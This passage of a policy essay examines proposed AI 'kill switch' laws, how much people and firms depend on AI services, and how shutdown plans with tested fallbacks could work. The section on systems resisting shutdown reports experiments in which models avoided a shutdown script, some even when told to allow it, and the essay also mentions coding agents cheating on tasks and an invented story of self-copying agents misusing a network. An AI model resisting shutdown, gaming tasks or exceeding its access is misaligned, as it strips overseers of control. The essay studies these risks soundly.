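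The other instruments avoid part of this problem by applying to companies instead of buildings. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market wherever it runs, though people elsewhere can still use it. The American bill sets no geographical limit on the secretary's orders to companies, so an order could stop a model for every customer in the world. Because the most powerful models come mainly from American companies, the US government would be the only one of the three that could stop many of them completely.

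Other governments have noticed. According to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), another story on Lieu's website, Reuters reported on 22 July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Onwurah had already cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners as an example of a decision in Washington that could upset Britain's plans.

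Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" because Britain relies heavily on foreign suppliers. He sells an alternative to those suppliers, so he has an interest in saying this, but his point about dependence is sound. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

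Lieu accepts that his bill, as written, would not affect models with published weights, which he calls "a difficult problem" in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He wants to deal with the most advanced closed models first because they are already hacking other companies. That order makes sense as long as closed models stay well ahead of open ones.

### Abuse by governments

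An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for other reasons. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic shows that such threats are plausible.

The American bill's fourth trigger would make such abuse easier. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task, which happens often. An official with a grudge could probably find such an incident at any large AI company, just as Charles II's lawyers could find a breach of London's charter. The order would still have to be proportionate, but the company would lose its customers while it challenged the order in court.

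Both proposals include some protection. The American secretary would have to report each order to Congress. The British minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. But the D.C. Circuit's review may be mild, as it was when that court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

The sponsors' best reply is that governments already shut down AI systems without a law written for that purpose. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process". The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 set no standard of danger that Anthropic could dispute, and it led the company to withdraw them from Americans as well. The bill would require the government to identify an incident and would allow it to choose a smaller measure. A narrower definition of loss of control would make this reply much stronger. Even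 then, a president could still use export law again, because the bill leaves the older powers in place.

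## Who depends on AI systems continuing to run, 2025–2026

An AI shutdown order in late 2026 could interrupt products that more than a billion people use. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. How much those people would lose depends on what the order covered. If it covered one version of an OpenAI model, they could use another version the same day. If it covered the whole company, they could switch to Google or Anthropic. If it covered the most capable models from every company, they would have only older or weaker models.

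### Users, firms and programmers

Most of OpenAI's users do not pay. Earlier in 2026, when OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, it reported just over 50 million subscribers. Business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue, and the company later said that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. These figures measure how widely people use AI, but not how badly they would miss it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts the same as an engineer who works with it all day.

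Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. Many companies in that group could presumably do without AI without serious losses. But managers don't always know how much their staff rely on it. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* points out that many employees use free public chatbots even when company policy forbids it.

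The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Even one use can take a long time to replace, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

Programmers probably depend on AI more than any other large group. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. An AI developer is not a typical firm, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found large effects among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who used autocomplete saved 40% more changes to their code. The increase reached 140% once they also used interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

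Those gains were much smaller for finished software than for the amount of code written, so losing the tools would reduce software releases much less than code output. Software already in use would keep running, though engineers might struggle to repair code they had not written.

### Evidence from outages

AI services already stop fairly often, usually for an hour or two. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at nearly the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for 34 minutes, and more errors followed. Claude had recovered by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours.

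According to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026), users in the United States filed over 35,000 problem reports about ChatGPT that day. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, also lists Gemini among the chatbots that failed. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together.

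Claude stopped again for about two hours on 29 September, during the American morning (NoCrash, *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026*, 2026), and for 76 minutes on 7 October (NoCrash, *Claude / Anthropic outage on October 7, 2026*, 2026). NoCrash warns that firms with automated processes often learn of a failure only when a customer complains. The company sells outage alerts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because people usually watch automated processes less closely than conversations.

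Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, studied 471 days of fault reports from American users (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). It counted the days when a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

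Part of that rise comes from Ookla calculating each median over the whole period. Almost nobody reported problems with Claude in early 2025, so once it had many more users, even a moderate fault could pass the threshold. ChatGPT's median fell between April 2025 and April 2026. The study is therefore better evidence that more people notice when Claude stops than that AI services are becoming less reliable.

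Economists have used ChatGPT outages to find out what people stop doing without it. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading fell during outages by roughly 10% of its average level. It compares this with a fall of 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut that affected 0.5% of American electricity customers. These figures don't show that traders depend more on ChatGPT than on electricity, because the power cut affected only a small share of customers, whereas an outage can affect ChatGPT's users everywhere. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* looked at five-minute intervals and found that trading by small investors fell by 5.6% during outages. Some of these investors may have traded later instead.

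Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 affected people's work for weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with programmers in countries that had no ban, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. The paper also checked whether Italians had switched to other models or disguised their location. They had few other models to switch to, since Claude did not launch in Europe until 2024. A block today would affect programmers more because coding agents do much more of their work, but programmers also have more alternatives.

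### Where a substitute is close at hand

Ordinary users change chatbots quickly. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app at nearly four times the previous day's rate (Tech Newsday, *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads*, 2026). Claude was already among the ten most popular American apps. By June, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market had fallen below half as more people chose Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Most people can also still use a search engine for simple questions. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites an estimate that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google.

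Businesses have alternatives too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts, possibly a response to competitors' price cuts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

If a government stopped OpenAI, rivals might not have enough computing power to take on all its users at once. Claude's global outage in early March came during a surge in downloads. In the third quarter, Anthropic was still buying short-term computing power at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, which suggests it had little spare capacity. Rivals could in principle rent OpenAI's idle chips, but they would need time to set them up.

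Competing services can also depend on the same building. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, partly blamed the September failure on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of its customers, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but did not say where it occurred. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies have identified no common cause. A firm that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude should still find out whether the two share a data centre.

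| What stops | Nearest substitute | Who would have the most trouble |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | Another version from the same company | Users attached to that version, and firms that must retest their software |
| One company's whole service | A rival's model, if the rival has room | Firms with systems built around the service |
| All frontier AI | Older or smaller models, search engines and human work | Programmers, and firms that no longer have staff to do the work |

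For most people, unlike the users who protested over GPT-4o, withdrawing one version would be only a nuisance.

The effect of stopping all frontier AI would depend on how good the models that anyone can download are. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put open and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American ones. If they are right, anyone with suitable hardware could keep working with a model nearly as good. This would make the shutdown less disruptive, but also less beneficial if the danger came from what such models can do.

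### The money behind AI companies

Anthropic disclosed its finances in detail because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reports from its securities filing. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

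These commitments would make a permanent shutdown very expensive, but Anthropic could afford a short one. A month without sales would have cost it a little under $6 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Mowshowitz stresses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised. Withdrawing a single model version would cost even less, because most customers would move to another Claude model.

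Anthropic's suppliers and lenders are also exposed. Augment lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business and a reported $36 billion chip lease, which bankers were dividing among many lenders. If only Anthropic closed, Amazon could rent its chips to other AI companies, whose business would have grown. If all frontier AI stopped, those companies would not need the chips either, and lenders would hold equipment worth much less than they had expected.

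Investors in technology shares lost money in the autumn even though AI models kept running. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the fall partly to doubts about how AI companies would finance their spending and what it would earn. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. An order to stop all frontier AI would probably cause a larger fall, and the official who signed it would take the blame.

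Anthropic's planned share sale would mean that more people lose money if the company closes. In early November it hoped to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that size, pension funds and ordinary savers would own part of the company.

### Whether AI companies are too big to fail

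A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that a government feels it must rescue the company. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the AI industry was becoming too big to fail, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a correction (TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*). In November the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee both pointed to the risks of an AI bubble (Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026)).

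Those warnings were mostly about investment and share prices. An ECB paper of 18 November covered the risks of banks relying on AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and they buy it from a small group of providers. They therefore share risks even when they use AI for different tasks. Two days later, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported similar concerns from Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official. The paper is more relevant to a shutdown decision than those warnings, because closing one provider could interrupt fraud checks at many banks at once.

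David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. That is a good argument if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but it would not help much if investors lost faith in the whole industry, since all five might run short of money together.

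Schneier and Sanders take the opposite view from Sacks and want the government to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, because the companies are "too valuable to let die". Yet they also describe the leading models as basically commodities with free competitors close behind, which would mean that customers would lose little if one company disappeared. Their better argument is that public ownership would keep skilled research teams together and let them work for the public instead of shareholders.

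A bailout and a shutdown are separate decisions. An AI company can go bankrupt while its models keep running, because a court or a buyer would want the income from them. A government can order a profitable company to stop running a dangerous model. But a government that had bailed out an AI company, or owned one, would lose money by ordering a shutdown, as Delaware might by dissolving a large company.

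### Lobbying, local taxes and national rivalry

AI companies and their investors have become large political donors. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The companies spent less on direct lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, and Meta more than $26 million.

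Some local governments depend on data centres for tax revenue. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of revenue in five localities where it was well established. A county at the top of that range has a strong reason to oppose closing a data centre, but less reason to oppose shutting down a single model, because the owner pays tax on the building and its computers whichever models they run.

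National governments also worry about falling behind rivals. The White House, concerned mainly about China, titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. An American order that stopped every frontier model in the country would leave Chinese developers in the lead, at least for a time. This is a serious objection to shutting down all American frontier AI unless China agrees to a similar shutdown. It is a much weaker objection to withdrawing one model version, because American companies would still have many others.

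Companies make the same argument about one another. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot get AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of this objection, though not the fear of foreign competitors.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, but the question did not ask them to give up a product they used. Public opposition to data centres may have more effect on politicians, because a new data centre can bother its neighbours long before anyone relies on it. According to Reuters, investors feared in November that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. Closing a data centre that already runs people's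 software is a much greater political risk than blocking a new one, which can win votes.

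## What the record of dissolution implies for AI shutdown

Alexander and Simon argue that legal rights would not stop people from turning off a dangerous AI that acts through a corporation. The state created the corporation and can dissolve it at its discretion, so they say an off-switch is "already in place". They were answering the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and others, who oppose legal rights for AI because such rights might prevent the shutdown of a dangerous system.

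Attorneys general can generally ask courts to dissolve harmful companies, but they seldom do, and judges do not always agree. A power that officials almost never use stops little harm directly, and it deters harm only if companies think officials might use it. The history of dissolution gives some reason to expect that governments will leave their new powers over AI unused too.

### The argument in five steps

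The argument from organizations to AI systems goes like this:

1. Governments have long had the authority to close organizations that do serious harm.
2. They have rarely used it against large organizations, even after repeated harm.
3. A main reason is that officials feared what closure would do to people who depended on the organization.
4. People depend on some AI systems in a similar way, or soon will.
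5. So officials with the power to shut down such a system will rarely use it, even when they should.

Governments have the authority to dissolve harmful organizations. Nearly every American state can revoke a corporation's charter, and courts in Britain and Japan have closed organizations that fought to stay open. The legal grounds are often narrow, but after PG&E and Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to felonies, an attorney general could have cited those pleas in asking a court to dissolve the companies.

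It is harder to say how often officials should have used the power. *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Ramirez's 2005 proposal for a new dissolution law, cites a study of the Fortune 500 from 1970 to 1980, which found that 115 of the companies had been convicted of a major crime or had paid civil penalties for serious illegal behaviour. Charter revocation had largely fallen out of use by then. But many of those offences would not have justified closing a company, and nobody has counted the ones that would. Repeat offenders such as PG&E are better evidence, because courts had already tried milder penalties on them.

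The large organizations that governments did close fit the argument, because JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual's branches and few outsiders relied on the Unification Church.

### Other reasons for leaving a company open

Officials may have rarely used their power to dissolve harmful organizations because they did not need it. A fine, an injunction or a change of leadership can often deal with the harm, as with Volkswagen. The threat of closure can also force a concession, as it did with TikTok.

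This explanation is incomplete, because officials do not always move on to closure when milder measures fail. Ohio did so in 1900 with the margarine company, but PG&E kept its licence after starting more fires while on probation, and Boeing broke one settlement and received another. The threat of dissolution also cannot do much to deter companies of that size when no state has carried it out against one in living memory.

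Ramirez suggests two other reasons why states leave the power unused. They do not want to drive companies away, and sudden revocation would disrupt the economy. Delaware's income from charters supports the first reason. The HSBC case supports the second, though Markoff's findings suggest that officials sometimes exaggerate the danger of disruption. Fear of disruption played no visible part in the Unocal case, so it does not explain every refusal.

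Dependence therefore explains the hardest cases, such as banks and utilities, better than it explains why the power to dissolve organizations is rarely used in general. This weakens the argument about AI, because some of the reluctance had other causes. But those causes have close equivalents in the case of AI. A government may want the tax revenue from data centres or fear falling behind China, and an official who prefers a milder measure than shutdown will nearly always be able to find one.

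### Whether AI creates the same dependence

Writers on AI risk have argued for several years that dependence on AI could make it hard to shut down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warned that as people delegate more tasks to AI, shutting it down could become "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". It compared the problem to illegal websites and Bitcoin, which governments cannot permanently shut down because many people are invested in keeping them going. The comparison fits models that anyone can download better than it fits a service like ChatGPT, which OpenAI can stop for everyone.

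Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that if AI were built into power grids, communications and the global financial system, it might be impossible to shut down without disrupting civilization. So far, the disruption from losing access to an AI system has been milder. Outages of an hour or two inconvenience many people, and the Pentagon says it replaced Claude in about seven months.

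Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization can keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find the system increasingly hard to stop because the organization has no workable alternative. On their account, dependence is a matter of degree, and people can reduce it by keeping their own skills and testing a fallback. They also note that a simple off-switch relies on someone noticing the danger in time, tracing it to parts they can reach, and stopping those parts without creating a greater hazard.

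Decision-makers can also depend on an AI system personally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method for analysing engineering accidents to AI, describes economic, operational and political reasons why people might refuse to take a system offline. It adds that decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on an AI project may, for psychological reasons, resist admitting that it has gone wrong. An attorney general who sues a company has usually had no part in creating it, whereas a minister asked to shut down a system that the same government bought and praised would be judging a decision made by colleagues or by themselves.

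The argument is therefore strong for shutting down all frontier AI and weak for withdrawing one model version. For shutting down one company's whole service, the strength of the argument depends mostly on how prepared the customers are.

### Systems that might resist shutdown

A different worry is that an AI system would resist being turned off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines arguments that it is hard to design capable agents that will accept shutdown when they would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He concludes that these arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

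In one experiment Thorstad discusses, researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the remaining avoidance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

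Thorstad writes about how agents behave, not whether officials would order a shutdown, and he does not argue that shutdown is easy. An official could be just as reluctant to stop an obedient system. The history of dissolution becomes more relevant the more reliably AI systems stop when told to, because they then more closely resemble companies that obey a court.

He also warns that some technical fixes carry a "safety tax", meaning they make the agent perform worse. In one method, researchers train an agent to favor neither longer nor shorter runs. He describes a game in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to extend play from two moves to five. An agent trained this way is about as likely to choose the short game as the long one, so on average it collects fewer coins. A developer losing customers to rivals may not accept worse performance, and might instead build a system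 that is harder to stop.

### Where organizations and AI systems differ

| | Organizations | AI systems | Effect on shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Usually months or years | Possibly hours | More urgent, with less time to be sure |
| Re-creation | Owners need time to form a new company | Anyone with the weights can copy them quickly | Less effective |
| Reversibility | Staff and customers leave for good | A provider can restart stored weights | Easier to order |
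| Rollback | No earlier version to return to | An older model is often available | Easier to order |
| Substitutes | Good for a small bank, poor for a power company | Good for one version, poor for all frontier AI | Easier if narrow, harder if broad |
| Legal rights | The organization has its own | The developer and users have rights, but the system does not | Slightly easier to order |
| Who can act | Often a single public official | Customers, providers, data centres and governments | Easier if narrow |

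Software can do damage much faster than a court can hear a case. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for dealing with AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The Unification Church kept operating for more than two years while courts considered its dissolution. A fast-moving AI system would have to be stopped before the hearing took place.

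Copying makes it harder to know which AI agent to shut down. *How to Count AIs* opens with an invented story in which a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, then brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of the agents has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility. If an official could not tell which agent was at fault, stopping only a few might miss it. The official might then have to suspend every model involved, which would hurt many more users.

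Shutting down an AI model can be less final than dissolving an organization because the model's weights can be kept. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, as Alexander and Simon note. An official who wrongly suspended one of these models could let it run again, although the developer may lose customers during the suspension. By contrast, no court could give Arthur Andersen back its staff and clients. Being able to reverse a suspension should make officials more willing to act, but it may also encourage people to wait the order out, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

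Returning to an older model would be easier than stopping altogether, but the older model may have the same fault. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI development, recommends letting existing systems keep running because this would reduce the material and political burden. That is sensible if the danger lies in more capable future models, but it does not help if people already use the dangerous system.

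AI systems have no legal rights of their own today. Alexander and Simon argue that even if a future system had a right to continue existing, a government could still suspend it as long as someone kept its weights and state. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, much as quarantine restricts a person's. They add that an endless suspension amounts to deletion, so they propose regular reviews at which the government might have to justify continuing it. The same reviews would benefit a developer and its customers. Developers already have legal rights that can defeat an order, as when Anthropic won one of its two cases.

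More people can stop an AI system than can revoke a charter, but the company that runs it may have the most to lose from stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. They also point out that a cautious company would bear the cost of a withdrawal while less careful competitors gained.

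### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government learns that an AI system used by banks and hospitals has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion. Shutting the system down would remove the danger but cost the users $200 million a day until they replaced it.

| | Without a tested fallback | With a tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
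| Time to replace the system | 60 days | 5 days |
| Cost of disruption | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result of shutdown | $7 billion loss | $4 billion gain |
| Lowest chance of disaster that justifies shutdown | 24% | 2% |

The danger is the same in both columns, so the choice depends on the fallback. Shutdown is worthwhile if replacement takes less than 25 days. Without a fallback, to justify shutdown the official would need to believe that the chance of disaster was above 24%, and may not have evidence that strong until the harm has begun.

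Shutting down an AI system that essential services rely on could plausibly cost $0.2 billion a day. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values undelivered electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour to estimate the damage from a hypothetical AI takeover of energy systems. At the lower price, a shutdown would cost that much if it left customers short of 20,000 megawatt-hours a day, roughly 0.2% of daily US electricity use.

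The example assumes that shutdown removes all the danger. If copies of the system survived and only half the danger went away, the benefit would fall to $2.5 billion, and replacement would have to take less than 12.5 days. The example also counts deaths and hardship as money and treats every day of disruption as equally costly, although in a hospital the first day without a system could be much worse than the tenth.

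### Blame and delay

An official may see the choice differently from the public, because everyone would notice the disruption caused by a shutdown but not the disaster it prevented. In the example, the chance of disaster without a shutdown is only one in ten, and after a shutdown it may be impossible to show that a disaster would have happened.

Suppose the official expects to take all of the blame for the disruption but only a fifth of the blame for a disaster, because the developer would take the rest. The expected harm then counts as $1 billion to the official instead of $5 billion. Even with the five-day fallback, shutdown would bring the official no personal advantage, although the public would gain $4 billion. If the official expected half of the blame for a disaster, the expected harm would count as $2.5 billion, and shutdown would be the safer choice for the official. Public attention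 can change these shares of blame quickly, as it did in Japan after Shinzo Abe's killing.

Waiting can also make a shutdown more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that dependence on a model would get worse as more people adopted it and used it for more sensitive work. Suppose that a year later the disruption costs $0.4 billion a day, and that replacement takes 15 days because some of the staff who knew the old procedures have left. A shutdown that was clearly worthwhile a year earlier would now cost $6 billion, more than the expected harm, which is still $5 billion.

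A short wait can still be wise. Suppose there is no fallback, but an investigation could settle within a week whether the danger is real. If a disaster is equally likely on any of the next 100 days, waiting a week adds about $0.35 billion in expected harm. There is then a 10% chance that the official will have to order the $12 billion shutdown, which adds $1.2 billion. The expected total is about $1.55 billion, compared with $12 billion for an immediate shutdown and $5 billion for doing nothing. This assumes that the official has a week to spare and that the investigation gives the right answer.

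### Designing a power that officials would use

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for a research group called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out early versions of many of the remedies now under discussion. They based their framework on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. A company would prepare for problems, monitor its models, act when something went wrong, and then repair or retire the model. The framework covers only models that developers control access to.

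With fixed triggers, a company would decide in advance what evidence requires action. One of the paper's examples is proof that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Managers would then hold an emergency meeting, restrict the model to approved customers who depend on it for safety, and move everyone else to the previous version.

A similar rule helps regulators close failing banks, but a bank's capital is a single number, and no one has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. If the company sets the trigger too low, staff will get false alarms and learn to ignore it. Ramirez faced a related problem when she proposed dissolving companies, or removing their managers, after three substantial violations. So many large companies had broken the law that she feared an economic crisis, and she suggested an amnesty of one to three years for past offences. Officials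 might also avoid recording a third violation if they feared the consequences. Fixed triggers therefore suit small, automatic steps better than a complete shutdown.

Imposing a duty to act has a poor record as a remedy, as the Unocal petition and the TikTok ban showed. A duty is more likely to work if the body responsible does not answer to politicians, as with the Italian regulator that blocked ChatGPT, or if someone else can ask a court to enforce it.

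O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies consider sharing the authority to stop a system. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the night security team shuts down a misbehaving model while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan allows it. If many people could order a shutdown lasting months, some would order one by mistake or out of malice. It would be safer to let many people order a pause of a few hours and require a higher authority to extend it.

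The framework describes five graded restrictions, from blocking individual users to shutdown. In between, a company can limit how often people use a model, remove some of its abilities or forbid certain uses. It can also cut off the general public while hospitals and emergency services keep their access. Courts did something similar with the optical companies in Ohio and Oregon.

Officials may never get beyond the mild steps, as happened with some repeat offenders that received one settlement after another. A plan can reduce this risk by stating what will happen next, and by what date, if the first step fails. For the same reason, Ramirez wanted deferred prosecution agreements to count as violations. She thought that if Arthur Andersen's misconduct over Sunbeam and Waste Management had counted as its first two violations, investors would have had a warning before Enron. She accepted that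 nobody can know what difference this would have made.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI. In the model, skills drop suddenly once AI becomes capable enough and return very slowly if the AI disappears. A society that had delegated a task for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. That seems far too pessimistic for skills that people can relearn from teachers and manuals. The paper treats the sudden drop and slow recovery as predictions that researchers still need to test.

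The paper's practical advice, to run "fire drills", does not depend on those extreme results. In one version of the model, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. Most firms would find one day a week without AI too expensive, but a hospital could instead practise a few essential tasks without it several times a year. The drills would maintain some skills and show roughly how long replacement takes, which determined the outcome in the invented example.

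O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree before an emergency on what they will fall back on if an AI system is shut down, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the fallback must be independent enough to survive the failure that made the shutdown necessary. For example, a second chatbot with the same flaw would not be adequate.

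A shutdown plan would combine these arrangements, much as a living will does for a large bank. It should name the person who can give the order, the customers who need help first and the fallback each will use. The customers should have tested those fallbacks, and the plan should record how long each changeover took. Officials are more likely to use a rehearsed plan than an untried one like Credit Suisse's.

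A developer has little reason to make it easy for customers to leave, and customers may not want to pay for a fallback they hope never to use. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require one. They also suggest exceptions to any promise that a service will stay online, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. Developers could share the losses from withdrawing a model through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The fund would need strict rules to stop careless developers from relying on careful ones to pay for their mistakes.

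Some uses of AI may have no adequate fallback. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to plan to remove it later.
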